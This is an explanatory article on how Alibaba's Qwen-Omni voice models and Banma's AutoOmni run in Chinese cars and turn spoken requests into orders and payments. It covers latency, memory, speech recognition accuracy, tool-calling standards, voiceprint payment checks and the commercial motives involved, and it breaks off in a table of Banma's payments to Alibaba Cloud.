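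Images go through a separate encoder, which in Qwen2.5-Omni divides a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four squares into one token. A camera frame of 1,120 by 560 pixels becomes 40 by 20 tokens, or 800, the same number the model uses for 32 seconds of speech. The car's software has to sample frames, because feeding the model every frame from every cabin camera would soon overwhelm it.

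If a passenger asks about a building the car has just passed, the model has to match the question to the right video frame. Qwen3.5-Omni does this using text timestamps that the software inserts among the sound and image tokens.

The newest version, from September 2026, adds a second audio encoder. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), it compares the signals from several microphones to capture where a sound comes from, how far away the source is and whether it moves. The Qwen Team does not mention cars, but this could help a car open the right window when a passenger says "Open my window."

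### The Thinker and the Talker

Once everything is in one sequence, a large language model called the Thinker writes either a text answer or an instruction for other software. A smaller model, the Talker, turns the answer into speech. The Qwen2.5-Omni report compares the Thinker to a brain and the Talker to a mouth.

The Talker starts before the Thinker has finished the sentence, so it has to set a tone of voice before the rest of the sentence is available. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it received both the words and the Thinker's internal numbers, which contain hints of what is coming. It needed the words too because the numbers mostly represent meaning, and two words with nearly the same meaning can sound completely different.

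In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker instead takes the answer as plain text, together with the internal numbers for sound and images. Other software can now inspect or replace the text before the Talker speaks it, which the Qwen Team gives as one reason for the change. A carmaker could use this step to apply a safety filter or correct a price. The check adds a delay, though, because a filter that needs the whole sentence has to wait for it.

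The Talker generates speech as codes, one 80-millisecond frame at a time. A small network adds finer detail to each frame, and another, Code2Wav, converts the codes into a waveform for the loudspeaker. The first frame can play as soon as it is ready, whereas the decoder in Qwen2.5-Omni also needed some of the frames that followed, so it had to wait for a block of them. The encoders also process speech in chunks while the person is still talking, so only the last chunk remains when the person stops.

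Text and speech advance at different rates, which can make a streaming voice skip words, mispronounce them or garble numbers. These errors would be awkward in a car that reads out prices and house numbers. Qwen3.5-Omni uses a rule called ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) to keep the speech from getting ahead of the text. At any point in a sentence, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far can't exceed the ratio for the whole sentence. If a training sentence has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, for example, the model can have produced at most 20 speech tokens after the first 4 text tokens.

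### How long a driver waits for an answer

The Qwen Team puts the shortest delay before Qwen3-Omni's first sound at 234 milliseconds and shows how it adds up:

- 72 ms to process the last piece of the speaker's request
- 88 ms for the Thinker's first token
- 57 ms for the Talker's first token
- 14 ms to fill in the detail of the first frame
- 3 ms to convert the frame into sound

With video as well as sound, the total rises to 547 milliseconds. These figures, which the Qwen Team calls theoretical, apply when there is no earlier conversation to process. They exclude network delay and the time it takes to detect that the speaker has finished.

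Conversations slow down when they share a machine. With six at once, the delay for sound grows from 234 to 1,172 milliseconds. This is an argument for using a chip in the car, which serves one cabin, rather than a data centre, where many customers share the machines.

But the chip has to generate speech at least as fast as it is played. In the Qwen Team's test, 80 milliseconds of speech took about 37.5 milliseconds to produce. On hardware a little more than twice as slow, the driver would hear gaps.

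The smaller Flash version of Qwen3.5-Omni needs 235 milliseconds to produce its first sound and the larger Plus version needs 435, again in theory. The delay can be longer in practice. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial from outside Alibaba, tested the older Qwen3-Omni on Alibaba's cloud service and measured an average of 702 milliseconds to the first sound, three times that model's theoretical figure. Most people would still accept such a pause in conversation. But the first sound may only be "let me check", and an agent that has to search for restaurants will take longer to say anything useful.

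The same tutorial tested the open weights on the testers' own hardware. With a standard software library, the model took about 146 seconds to produce its first sound. The library caused the delay. With a faster program called vLLM, the Thinker produced its first text in 516 milliseconds, but in March 2026 the fast version of the Talker existed only in Alibaba's cloud. A carmaker that downloaded Qwen3-Omni at that time would have had to write much of the speech software itself or buy it from a firm such as Banma.

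By October, open software described in the *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) could serve the whole Qwen3-Omni chain, from Thinker to waveform. Its developers tested it on two Nvidia H200s, data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the test is weak evidence of how it would run in a car.

### How well the models recognise speech

Researchers measure speech recognition by its error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. For Chinese, they usually count characters instead of words. The Qwen Team reports results on WenetSpeech, a Chinese test with one set of recordings from the internet and another from meetings.

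| Model | Published | Internet recordings | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | April 2026 | 4.30% | 5.84% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | September 2026 | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | September 2026 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | September 2026 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | September 2026 | 14.2% | 16.7% |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus appears twice, with different scores on the same test. Changes in the test procedure can apparently move a score by about a point, so the gaps between the Qwen models and ByteDance's Seed are too small to show which is better. ByteDance sells Seed under the Doubao name, and on this evidence a carmaker has no reason to prefer Qwen to Doubao for recognising Mandarin. Google's model is much weaker on this test, though Alibaba chose the test and ran it.

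Neither set of recordings resembles a car at motorway speed with the radio on. A harder test in *Qwen3.8-Omni* comes closer to the conversation of a family on a long drive. It uses meetings in which people talk over one another, and it counts a word as wrong if the model attributes it to the wrong speaker. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had an error rate of 17.2 per cent, or roughly one error in every six words, compared with 89.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

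The small models that fit in a car have more trouble with dialects. In one experiment, the Qwen Team gave Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash twelve hours to improve a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at understanding Sichuanese. The larger model analysed the smaller one's mistakes and created 3,413 training examples. The small model's character error rate fell from 25.79 to 15.30 per cent. A supplier could evidently tune a small model to a dialect quickly and cheaply, but with about one character in seven wrong, it would still get many addresses wrong.

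The model must also answer well once it has recognised the words. The Qwen Team found a "substantial gap" between Qwen3.5-Omni's answers to spoken questions and its answers to the same questions in text. The team trained the model to answer spoken questions as it answered written ones, but in September it still called spoken questions more challenging.

### Why size matters in a car

To calculate how many bytes of memory a model's weights take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per weight and divide by eight. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, which means Qwen2-7B takes up 14 gigabytes. It fits into 3.5 gigabytes only at 4 bits per weight.

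Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software chooses a step size for each small group of weights so that the 16 values span the group's range. With a step of 0.1, it stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and later reads it back as 0.2. Every weight becomes slightly wrong, but the errors partly cancel out across billions of weights, and a well-quantised model usually loses little quality. The step sizes also take up memory. Storing one 16-bit step size for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

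| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoOmni-4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| AutoOmni 2.0-23B-A3B | 23 billion | 46 GB | 23 GB | 11.5 GB |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, all parts | 34.5 billion | 69 GB | 34.5 GB | 17 GB |

The "30B" in Qwen3-Omni's name covers only the Thinker. The Talker adds 3 billion parameters, and the encoders and sound generator add about 1.5 billion more. Qwen3.5-Omni is too large to run in a car. The Qwen Team says it has "hundreds of billions" of parameters, and even 200 billion would take up 100 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model that runs in a car therefore has to be a much smaller Qwen model than the one with the best published scores.

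Besides its weights, the model stores data in working memory about every token in the conversation so far. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a model of Qwen3-Omni's size, an hour of continuous listening would need 4.5 gigabytes at Qwen3-Omni's token rate and half as much at Qwen3.5-Omni's. Newer Qwen models save further memory by condensing older context into a summary of fixed size. The car's maps, screens and games also need memory.

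Chipmakers advertise speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. 42HOW's *Will The FREELANDER 8 Redefine Luxury in EVs?* lists Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8397, the cockpit chip in the Freelander 8, at up to 320 TOPS. A model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, so 320 TOPS would in theory allow more than 50,000 tokens a second. No car will come near that, because the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory for each new token. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 1.5 gigabytes, so memory that delivered 150 gigabytes a second would limit the model to 100 tokens a second.

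This explains the appeal of the mixture-of-experts design for cars. On the same hardware, a conventional model with 23 billion parameters would have to fetch all 11.5 gigabytes for every token and would generate only 13 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts version could generate as many as 100.

Qualcomm says the 8397 can run models with tens of billions of parameters and can recognise speech and reason without a network, Internet Info Agency reported in June 2026. In principle, this is possible if the carmaker installs enough memory, but 钛媒体's *博世斩获国内头部车企AI智能座舱项目定点，基于骁龙8397打造* reported a memory shortage across the car industry that month.

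Carmakers are looking for ways to reduce the cost. BAIC's Arcfox cars run the cabin and driver assistance on a single Snapdragon 8775 chip. BAIC's deputy general manager, Liu Yu, told 王 and 凌 that the developers had the two systems share memory and trimmed the models to fit. In the same article, William Li, the chairman of the electric carmaker Nio, called for pooling computing power and memory across the whole car.

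Older cars cannot catch up through software alone. The first vehicles with the 8397 and the more powerful 8797 debuted only at the Beijing show, according to Internet Info Agency's *Qualcomm Showcases Automotive Intelligence Advances with Ecosystem Partners at Beijing Auto Show* (2026). So in most cars already on the road, a Qwen assistant will have to work mainly from the cloud.

### Nvidia's Thor: a plan, not a product

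Alibaba said only that it "is adapting" Qwen-Omni to run on Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, so press reports that said the Beijing system runs on Nvidia chips went too far. The confusion is understandable, because Alibaba's next paragraph describes a cabin assistant "deployed on NVIDIA DRIVE AGX platform". Alibaba doesn't name a car in either paragraph or connect Thor with the nine carmakers, and the work concerns only the half of the design that runs in the car.

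Alibaba had presented a similar plan for Thor's predecessor, Orin, in 2024, so a second announcement is not strong evidence that a product is near. A Thor computer in the cabin also doesn't necessarily run Qwen. S&P Global's *Pateo and NVIDIA collaborate to debut software-hardware integrated AI box solution* describes an "AI Box" that Pateo, a Chinese cockpit supplier, is developing on Thor. Pateo has also won an order for an AI box that combines Pateo's own on-device model with one from ByteDance. The argument for adding a box is that the chips already in cars are too weak to keep up with new models.

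### Qualcomm and AutoOmni: what has shipped

Banma announced its package, then spelled "Auto Omni", at Alibaba's Apsara Conference on 26 September 2025. It combined a customised version of Qwen-Omni, adapted to run on the Snapdragon 8397, with Banma's own applications. Banma had developed it with the Qwen team and Qualcomm and planned mass production for 2026, according to Pandaily's *Zebra Zhixing Unveils “Auto Omni,” an On-device Multimodal AI Stack for Cars* (2025). Banma called itself the first to put Qwen3-Omni into a production system for cars, although no car with that system was on sale.

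Banma formally launched AutoOmni on 5 June 2026 at a Qualcomm event in China. The model by then came in sizes from 3 to 30 billion parameters, according to MarkLines' *Alibaba subsidiary Banma Intelligence launches AutoOmni full-modal on-device large model*. DoNews' *斑马智能发布行业首个全模态端侧大模型AutoOmni* (2026) adds that it responded to safety-related observations in under 500 milliseconds in a car. That would be quick for a model on a cockpit chip, but the article is a machine-generated summary of Banma's claims and doesn't describe the test.

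Counterpoint Research described two Banma demonstrations at the exhibition. AutoOmni ran in a car with the new 8397 chip, while AutoClaw, Banma's agent service, ran in a car with the older 8295. This fits the products' memory requirements, because AutoClaw is one of Banma's cloud products and needs less from the car's own chip.

AutoOmni has shipped in the Freelander 8, a large SUV from a brand that Chery and Jaguar Land Rover created together. *这次云栖，斑马智能亮出了从汽车到具身智能的入场券* (郑, 2026), on the technology site 雷峰网, names the Freelander 8 as the first car with Banma's on-device model on the 8397. FREELANDER (2026) announced on 4 August that the first mass-production cars for China had left the factory in Changshu. The six-seat version went on sale on 3 September at a list price from 319,900 yuan, or 299,900 with a launch offer, according to 新浪科技's *FREELANDER神行者8 大六座版正式上市，限时权益价29.99万元起* (2026).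 Deliveries began on 19 September, according to 爱范儿's *斑马智能发力AI原生车概念，展示AutoOmni、AutoClaw 解决方案* (2026).

Banma therefore kept to its 2026 schedule. The evidence is solid for the car itself but weaker for the model in it, because the 爱范儿 and 雷峰网 articles both read like promotion for Banma. Neither describes a drive with the network switched off, the obvious test. It is also unclear which size of AutoOmni the first buyers received.

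Four days after deliveries began, Banma announced AutoOmni 2.0-23B-A3B. According to 财经网's *斑马智能发布端模型AutoOmni2.0* (2026), Banma claims that the model matches cloud models with ten times as many parameters on ordinary cabin tasks, and reaches 80 to 90 per cent of their ability on complex ones. These are the company's own figures, without a named test. Even so, they support the division between car and cloud, since Banma concedes that a larger model does better on complex tasks.

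Banma also claims that its quantisation preserves more than 99 per cent "fidelity" and that the model uses at least 50 per cent less working memory. Fidelity could mean several things. If it means the share of the benchmark score that the model keeps, 99 per cent would be excellent. But if it means the share of tokens that stay the same, a 50-token instruction would come out unchanged only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Many of the changed instructions would still be correct, but one with a wrong digit in an address would not be.

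More cars should follow, though perhaps slowly. According to 郑, ten carmakers have chosen Banma's on-device model for future cars, and the software also runs on chips from Nvidia, Unisoc and the carmaker Xpeng. Bosch does not plan to start producing an 8397-based cockpit for a leading Chinese carmaker until the third quarter of 2027, 钛媒体 reported. Banma said less about Qwen in its 2026 claims than in its 2025 announcement. AutoOmni began as a version of Qwen-Omni, but Banma may have changed it substantially by version 2.0.

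### Qwen-Drive is a different system

In September 2026 the Qwen team released another model for cars, Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, which is designed for autonomous driving. It interprets the scene around a vehicle and plans its path, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases open-source model for autonomous driving* (2026). The team developed it with Huazhong University of Science and Technology from Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, adding separate parts that build a three-dimensional view of the surroundings and generate the car's trajectory. One version of the planning part learned by imitating examples of driving. The other had further training by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts it towards the better ones.

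Qwen-Drive is easy to confuse with the Qwen assistant because they share a name and technology, and the vision-language model inside Qwen-Drive can still answer questions about pictures. But a driving model that misjudges a gap can cause a crash, which is more serious than the wrong order that results when an assistant misunderstands a request. The release consists of code, weights and demonstration data under an open licence, with no mention of a specific car.

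Carmakers also buy cabin and driving systems separately. 爱范儿 lists four brands that chose Banma for the cabin, and all four use another company's driving system: IM Motors uses Momenta's, Hongqi uses Zhuoyu's, Freelander uses Huawei's, and Denza uses that of its parent, BYD. A Qwen assistant in the cabin therefore doesn't mean that Qwen is involved in driving the car.

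## How does a spoken request become a paid order?

In Alibaba Cloud's published example for the Hongqi HS6 PHEV, a driver asks in one sentence to go to Peking University, have lunch at a good roast duck restaurant on the way, and reach Terminal 3 of the airport before 5 pm. Alibaba Cloud identifies the intents as navigation, a restaurant recommendation and an airport transfer with a deadline.

Separating the three is the easier part of the work, because they also limit one another:

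- The airport has to come last.
- The restaurant has to be near the route and open at lunchtime.
- The time spent at the university and at lunch has to leave enough for the drive to the airport.

The driver also leaves a lot unsaid. "Terminal 3" is enough to identify the airport, because only one of Beijing's two large airports has a Terminal 3. "On the way" is less clear, since lunch could come before or after the university. The driver also doesn't say how long the visit will last, so Qwen has to assume a length or ask before it can work out a timetable. Alibaba hasn't explained which it does.

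Qwen gets information about places and live traffic from Amap. Alibaba (2025) said Amap's database had more than 200 million places when it connected the service to the Qwen phone app. In the Hongqi, Qwen calls an Amap agent in the cloud and bases its recommendations on the results, according to Gasgoo's *AI at the Helm, Will the Auto Industry Face a Reshuffle?* (2026).

Amap launched an agent for cars under its own name on 22 April 2026, two days before the Beijing announcement. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the agent's design in more detail than Alibaba has given for the Hongqi. A language model only interprets the request and writes search queries. A separate part checks every place, route and charging station against Amap's database before the driver gets an answer. In one example, the driver asks for "the amusement park with Transformers", and the agent identifies it as Universal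 Beijing Resort.

This check can stop the model from inventing a restaurant, but it can't detect that the driver meant a different park or that a restaurant still in the database closed last week. Internet Info Agency's claim that the check eliminates the risk of hallucinations is therefore overstated.

Amap built this agent on Qwen, and Li Auto was the first carmaker to integrate it. A Qwen model may therefore be planning trips in Li Auto's cars even if another company's model runs the main assistant.

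### Checking the plan against the deadline

To find out whether the plan works, the software adds up the driving times and the stops. All the numbers in this timetable are invented:

| Step | Time needed | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Peking University | 45 min | 10:15 | 11:00 |
| Visit (assumed length) | 90 min | 11:00 | 12:30 |
| Drive to the restaurant | 20 min | 12:30 | 12:50 |
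| Lunch (assumed length) | 80 min | 12:50 | 14:10 |
| Drive to Terminal 3 | 70 min | 14:10 | 15:20 |
| Spare time | 100 min | 15:20 | 17:00 |

To reach the airport by 17:00, the car has to leave the restaurant by 15:50. If the university visit lasts two hours longer than assumed, the car arrives at 17:20, which is too late. The software could then shorten lunch, move it to before the visit, look for a restaurant closer to the airport road, or tell the driver that it can't meet all three requests.

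To choose among ten restaurants, the planner needs twenty driving times, from the university to each restaurant and from each restaurant to the terminal. These should be forecasts, because traffic at 10:15 is a poor guide to traffic at 14:10. Language models make mistakes in long sums, so it is safer to leave the arithmetic to the map service or another ordinary program.

A plan also needs rechecking during the day. According to Internet Info Agency, Amap's agent calculates detours ahead of time when it predicts congestion. In an electric car, it also adds charging stops when the battery runs low and combines them with meals where possible.

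According to 环球网's *千问首次上车* (2026), the Hongqi system shows its suggestions on the car's screen and can also open an app in the car, presumably the navigation app in this case. Alibaba has not published an example of Qwen rejecting a plan because it would miss the deadline. The system may check the deadline properly or only put the stops in a sensible order.

### How a model calls a tool

Tool calling is the name for the way an agent uses other software: the model writes a structured request and an ordinary program carries it out. To find the restaurant, the model might write something like this (the tool is invented):

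`search_places(query="roast duck", near="Peking University", open_at="12:50")`

The program checks the format of the inputs, runs the search and returns a list of restaurants, each with an ID number. The model can then use that number in its next request, such as one for the driving time. This is safer than using the name, since a popular restaurant may have twenty branches in one city.

*DiMA* (2025) describes a working system of this kind, the ride-hailing company DiDi's assistant for ordering rides. DiDi's engineers collected functions that deal with places, such as `POI_search()` and `Get_current_location()`, from the company's code and labelled them by what they do. The assistant selects functions from this pool and calls them in sequence until it has a starting point, a destination and any stops in between. It then plans the order.

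A model can also have the right tool and fail to use it correctly. The paper *MapAgent* (2025) examines a question that required the distances and travel times between several places, which a trip tool could have supplied in a single call. OctoTools, a competing agent framework, didn't call the tool correctly and made nine calls with inputs unrelated to the question. The program that checks the inputs may not catch these errors, because a search for the wrong place is still a valid search.

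### MCP and A2A

Connecting an assistant to each outside service takes work, and companies have developed standards to reduce that work. BYD says the platform behind its assistant, Didi Xia, supports two of these standards, MCP and A2A.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. A map company can offer its functions through MCP by running a program called an MCP server. The assistant's software requests a list of the server's tools, with their names, descriptions and required inputs. The model picks a tool, the software sends the call to the server, and the server returns the result in a standard format. The map company can add a tool later without anyone rewriting the assistant.

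A2A, short for Agent2Agent, lets one agent hand a task to another. Google published it in April 2025. Each agent has an "agent card", a short file that lists its skills, its network address and how callers must identify themselves. The calling agent sends a task and receives updates on whether the other agent is working on it, has finished, has failed or needs more information. If a driver orders a coffee without choosing a size, the food agent can send back a request for the size, and the in-car assistant can ask the driver.

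MCP and A2A differ in who plans the steps. With MCP, the carmaker's model has to call separate tools for searching menus, filling a basket and paying, in the right order. With A2A, it can pass on "a latte, ready in twenty minutes", and the food agent plans the steps. This is simpler for the carmaker, but its model may get no information about the shops that the food agent left out.

Common standards can greatly reduce the work of connecting carmakers to services. Linking ten carmakers to twenty services individually would take 200 separate connections, but with a common standard each of the 30 companies adapts its own software once. 杨 reports BYD's claim that its platform is "100%" compatible with both protocols, but doesn't say which of them Taobao Instant Commerce, Fliggy or Alipay uses. Compatibility only means that the two sides can exchange messages, so a restaurant can still reject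 the order.

### Qwen in charge, or the carmaker in charge

In the Hongqi, Qwen plans the task and calls Alibaba's services. One model has the whole request, so it can choose a faster lunch if the driver has to be at the airport by a certain time. But Hongqi depends on Alibaba for nearly every step, and if Qwen misunderstands the request, every service receives the wrong instruction.

BYD has put its own assistant, Didi Xia, between the driver and Alibaba. Didi Xia works with Qwen and each of Alibaba's services separately, so BYD can replace one without losing the others. But Didi Xia then has to keep their work consistent. If the hotel agent finds a room only for the following night, Didi Xia has to pass the new date to the navigation agent.

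Alipay designed version 3.0 of its in-car assistant for carmakers that want to keep control. The carmaker controls the spoken conversation, while Alipay deals with the merchants and processes the payment in the background, according to 爱范儿's *Agent 上车元年，支付宝造了一个行动座舱* (2026).

Alipay's in-car assistant may have brought voice ordering to more cars than the Qwen deals have. 凤凰网科技's *支付宝发布车载助手3.0* (2026) reports Alipay's claim that more than 80 car brands have chosen the assistant. Alipay said that BYD, Li Auto, Chery, Freelander, Changan's Deepal, BAIC's Arcfox and two Dongfeng brands, among others, were already delivering cars with it, and that Zeekr would start updating its cars after the Guangzhou show. Counting Geely, which owns Zeekr, six of the nine carmakers on Alibaba's April list have a brand that uses or plans to use the assistant. Version 3.0 came out on the day of the announcement,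 so some of the cars already on the road probably had an earlier version.

### From the menu to the doorstep

The Qwen phone app shows most clearly how a complete food order works, because journalists have tried it. Alibaba (2026) opened the ordering function for public testing in China on 15 January.

A Yicai Global reporter who tried to order coffee first had to link a Taobao account (Yicai Global, *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*). The app then suggested an Americano from the coffee chain Luckin and a delivery address based on the user's location. The reporter could tap "Choose it" and pay with Alipay. Michigan Public (2026) describes a similar process for milk tea, in which the app shows drinks from nearby shops and the customer picks one and adds any preferences.

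So in both cases the customer chose from a few options the app had selected. Someone who accepts the first suggestion lets the software choose the shop. The app applies available discounts automatically, so the final price can differ from the menu price.

A request for film tickets has more details that can go wrong before payment. A customer might ask for two seats in the back row at around 8 pm on a film's opening day. 勃潺 (2026) reported in *一句话可实现推荐、购票、选座,千问APP开始接入大麦* that the Qwen app finds a cinema and a showing and reserves the seats. The customer can change the time or seats on a separate page, then confirms the order, pays inside the chat and receives a code for collecting the tickets. A driver can't safely use a page like that, so an in-car assistant has to read out the important details or wait until the car has stopped.

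A moving car also has no delivery address, so the order has to go to the driver's home or hotel, timed for the arrival, or to a shop on the route where the driver collects it. If a café is 25 minutes away and needs 10 minutes to make a coffee, the software should have it start in about 15 minutes so that the coffee doesn't go cold before the driver arrives. It should also adjust the start time if the car gets stuck in traffic.

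Once the shop has accepted the order, tracking it is comparatively easy. The assistant gets the current status from the delivery service and reads it out. On 11 May, Alibaba (2026) connected the phone app to the full Taobao and Tmall catalogue of more than four billion products and announced that the app's agents could handle order management, logistics and after-sales service. Alibaba Cloud promised parcel tracking for the cars but didn't mention cancelling an order or requesting a refund by voice, so drivers may need their phones for those.

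### Who confirms, and how the system knows who is speaking

Alibaba says customers using the phone app must explicitly confirm a payment before Alipay takes the money. At launch, this payment method worked only for Taobao Instant Commerce. Customers who found other goods through Qwen still had to complete the purchase in the Taobao app.

At the Beijing show, Alipay and Banma presented a system that lets drivers order and pay by voice instead of by tapping. It combines Alipay's AI Pay with Banma's Yan AI. In their example, a driver asks for two cinema tickets, the system selects the showing and seats, and the driver confirms the payment by voice. The companies said they had completed testing with major carmakers, and that these carmakers planned to introduce the function in new models in the second half of 2026 (Business Wire, *Banma Intelligence and Alipay Launch AI Cockpit Solution*, 2026).

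A driver confirming a payment by voice can catch a mistake after hearing "Two tickets for 8 pm, 96 yuan, shall I pay?" but not after hearing only "Shall I pay?" Neither company has published the wording or said whether the system must read out the total. Bacudo (2026), in *Banma, Alipay launch voice payment system for cars*, notes that it is unclear how much of a purchase a driver can complete hands-free and what safeguards a moving vehicle needs.

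The payment system also has to check that the voice belongs to the account holder and not to a child in the back seat. Alipay's version 3.0 uses a voiceprint for this. Software turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares it with a list stored earlier. If the two are similar enough, the system accepts the speaker. Requiring a closer match makes it harder for a relative or a recording to get through, but the system will then sometimes reject an owner who has a cold. Alipay hasn't published how often its system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one.

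The owner has to authorise voiceprint payment first. A second control, from Alipay's parent company, Ant Group, limits which services the AI can use, and the owner can change or withdraw these permissions at any time. If the permissions are specific enough, the owner could let the agent pay for parking but not order dinner.

BYD also registers voiceprints. According to 杨, when a driver says a greeting such as "Hello Xiao Di, let's get to know each other", the car stores the voice and starts a personal memory for that speaker. The car can then pick the right playlist, but 杨 doesn't mention BYD using voiceprints to approve payments.

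Alipay hasn't published a technical description of how the check works in cars, but its developer guide for smart-glasses payments covers a similar problem. The customer first links the glasses to an Alipay account on the phone and reads a text aloud. For each payment, the manufacturer's software checks that the link still exists and sends Alipay a recording of the spoken request. If the amount is over the limit, the customer must pay on the phone. If the car system follows the same rules, Banma's promise that drivers need "no phone" may be true only for small purchases.

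The guide also covers payments whose result is unknown, in which case the customer has to check with the merchant. This can easily happen if the car loses its signal just after the driver says yes. If the agent then tries again, it could pay for the same dinner twice. The usual protection is a unique number for each order, which lets the payment service detect a repeat attempt and not charge for it.

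### 120 million orders in six days

The Qwen phone app has shown that this process can work for a very large number of people. At the launch in January, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia had it order 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain, and they arrived shortly afterwards. On 6 February, Alibaba started a 3 billion yuan Spring Festival promotion. The app took more than 10 million orders in the first nine hours, 勃潺 reported. After six days the total had passed 120 million, with nearly half the orders coming from county areas outside the big cities, according to *AI购物时代开启!千问6天AI订单量破1.2亿单* (崔, 2026).

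These are Alibaba's own figures, and they come from a giveaway. Spread over these 120 million orders, the whole budget would come to 25 yuan each, enough for a milk tea. The figures are good evidence that the system can handle about 20 million orders a day, but not that people would use it as much at full price or order this way while driving.

Alipay recorded more than 120 million AI Pay transactions between 5 and 11 February. These are probably almost all the same purchases as those in the Qwen app's figure, because the app pays through Alipay and the two periods nearly coincide. Adding the two figures would count most of the drinks twice.

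Alibaba didn't publish how many orders were late, wrong or cancelled. A post on an investor forum, Longport's *Qwen gives away 10 million cups of milk tea*, compares the first day's rush on tea shops to a "saturation attack". It is a weak source, but it is plausible that shops were overwhelmed, since software can accept orders much faster than staff can make the drinks. An extra half-hour wait is worse for a driver who has left the motorway to collect a drink than for someone at home, because it delays the journey.

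In June, Alibaba extended ordering beyond its own shops by opening the app to outside brands and their agents, including KFC, Luckin and airlines (Li, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*). This gives customers more choice but adds another company that may be responsible for a mistake.

### Who pays for a wrong order?

The user agreement for Alibaba's phone assistant puts much of the risk on the customer, but it dates from March 2025, before the assistant could place orders. It covers Tongyi, the forerunner of the Qwen app. The assistant may use outside services, and the operating company accepts no responsibility for their accuracy or for disputes that result. Users are responsible for everything that happens under their account, unless the company is at fault.

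The Qwen usage policy that took effect on 13 December 2025, a month before the ordering function launched, makes users bear the consequences of decisions and actions they base on the assistant's answers. This rule appears in a paragraph about serious matters such as credit, law and medicine, so it is a poor guide to who bears the consequences when the software itself orders the wrong meal.

China's Civil Code limits such clauses by voiding any standard term that unreasonably frees the company that wrote it from liability. But the general right to return online purchases within seven days doesn't cover fresh or perishable goods, so a customer can't use it to return an unwanted meal.

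The position is even less clear in a car, where one order may involve the carmaker, Qwen, a delivery platform, a restaurant and Alipay. Gasgoo points out that responsibility for booking errors remains unclear when an agent makes decisions about a user's money and time. A likely answer depends on where the mistake happened:

- If the restaurant packs the wrong dish, the customer can complain to the restaurant or the delivery platform, as with any other order.
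- If the assistant hears "ten" instead of "two", reads the order back correctly as ten and the driver says yes, the driver will probably have to pay.
- If the assistant reads out two portions and orders ten, or orders without asking, the customer has a strong case against the company that runs it.
- If the system accepts the wrong person's voice, the dispute is mainly with the payment service.

This is an inference from how the chain works, and no known court ruling or in-car contract confirms it. In the second and third cases, the outcome would depend on proof of what the assistant read out before the driver agreed. The driver is unlikely to have a recording, but the companies might.

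## Why do Alibaba and the carmakers want this?

A carmaker earns most of its money from a car when it sells the car. Alibaba could earn money from the same car for years by charging for the requests Qwen handles in the cloud and taking a share of what the driver spends.

A rough calculation shows how the two compare. At the developer price of Qwen4-Max, an exchange costs about 0.4 US cents, so a driver who made ten requests a day would bring Alibaba Cloud about 15 dollars a year, or roughly 100 yuan. A driver who ordered a 40-yuan meal once a week would spend 2,080 yuan a year, and a commission of 10 per cent would come to 208 yuan. (The driver's habits and the commission are invented.)

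But the driver might have ordered many of those meals from Alibaba on their phone anyway. If only one order in five is new, the car adds about 42 yuan, and the fees for the model are worth more to Alibaba than the food orders. An order that would otherwise have gone to Meituan, Alibaba's main competitor in food delivery, also counts as new. The car's value to Alibaba depends on how much business it adds or protects, which can't be judged from the number of orders alone.

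### Voice ordering before the Beijing show

Drivers could order food by voice in at least one car before Alibaba promised the feature in April. Banma's draft listing document of March 2026 describes an ordering app, developed by Banma and Taobao Instant Commerce, that was already running in the L6, an electric saloon from IM Motors. The L6 was also the first production car with Yan AI, whose language functions Banma builds on Qwen. So the L6, made by one of the nine carmakers on Alibaba's list, very probably used a Qwen model to take food orders before the Beijing show. Banma also developed a Qwen-based voice assistant for a global carmaker it doesn't name, and that carmaker now fits the assistant as standard in every model it sells in China.

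The orders don't seem to have brought in much money. When someone buys something through an app on Banma's platform, Banma can take a commission, which it describes only as a percentage agreed in advance. Banma, the carmaker and the owner of the app share the revenue. Banma began signing commission agreements in 2023 and had 22 partners by the end of 2025, up from two a year earlier, but it still described commissions as a small part of its income. Alibaba paid Banma 9.5 million yuan in 2025 for everything it bought, including software, so any commission it paid on food orders was less than that.

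Banma expects this to change. It cites a forecast by the consultancy CIC that China's market for in-car platform services will grow 64.8 per cent a year from 2024 to reach 14.7 billion yuan in 2030. These services include entertainment and navigation as well as shopping. The growth rate implies that the market was worth only about 0.7 billion yuan in 2024. The forecast may be right, but it depends on a very small market growing twentyfold in six years.

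### More money for computing, less for maps

Sales of cloud computing are easier to document. Because Alibaba and SAIC control Banma, Hong Kong's listing rules require it to set annual limits on its dealings with them. Banma's chapter on these transactions gives past amounts and proposed caps, in millions of yuan:

| Payment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Cap 2026 | Cap 2027 | Cap 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
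| Banma to Alibaba Cloud | 59.4 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 96 | 118 | 149 |
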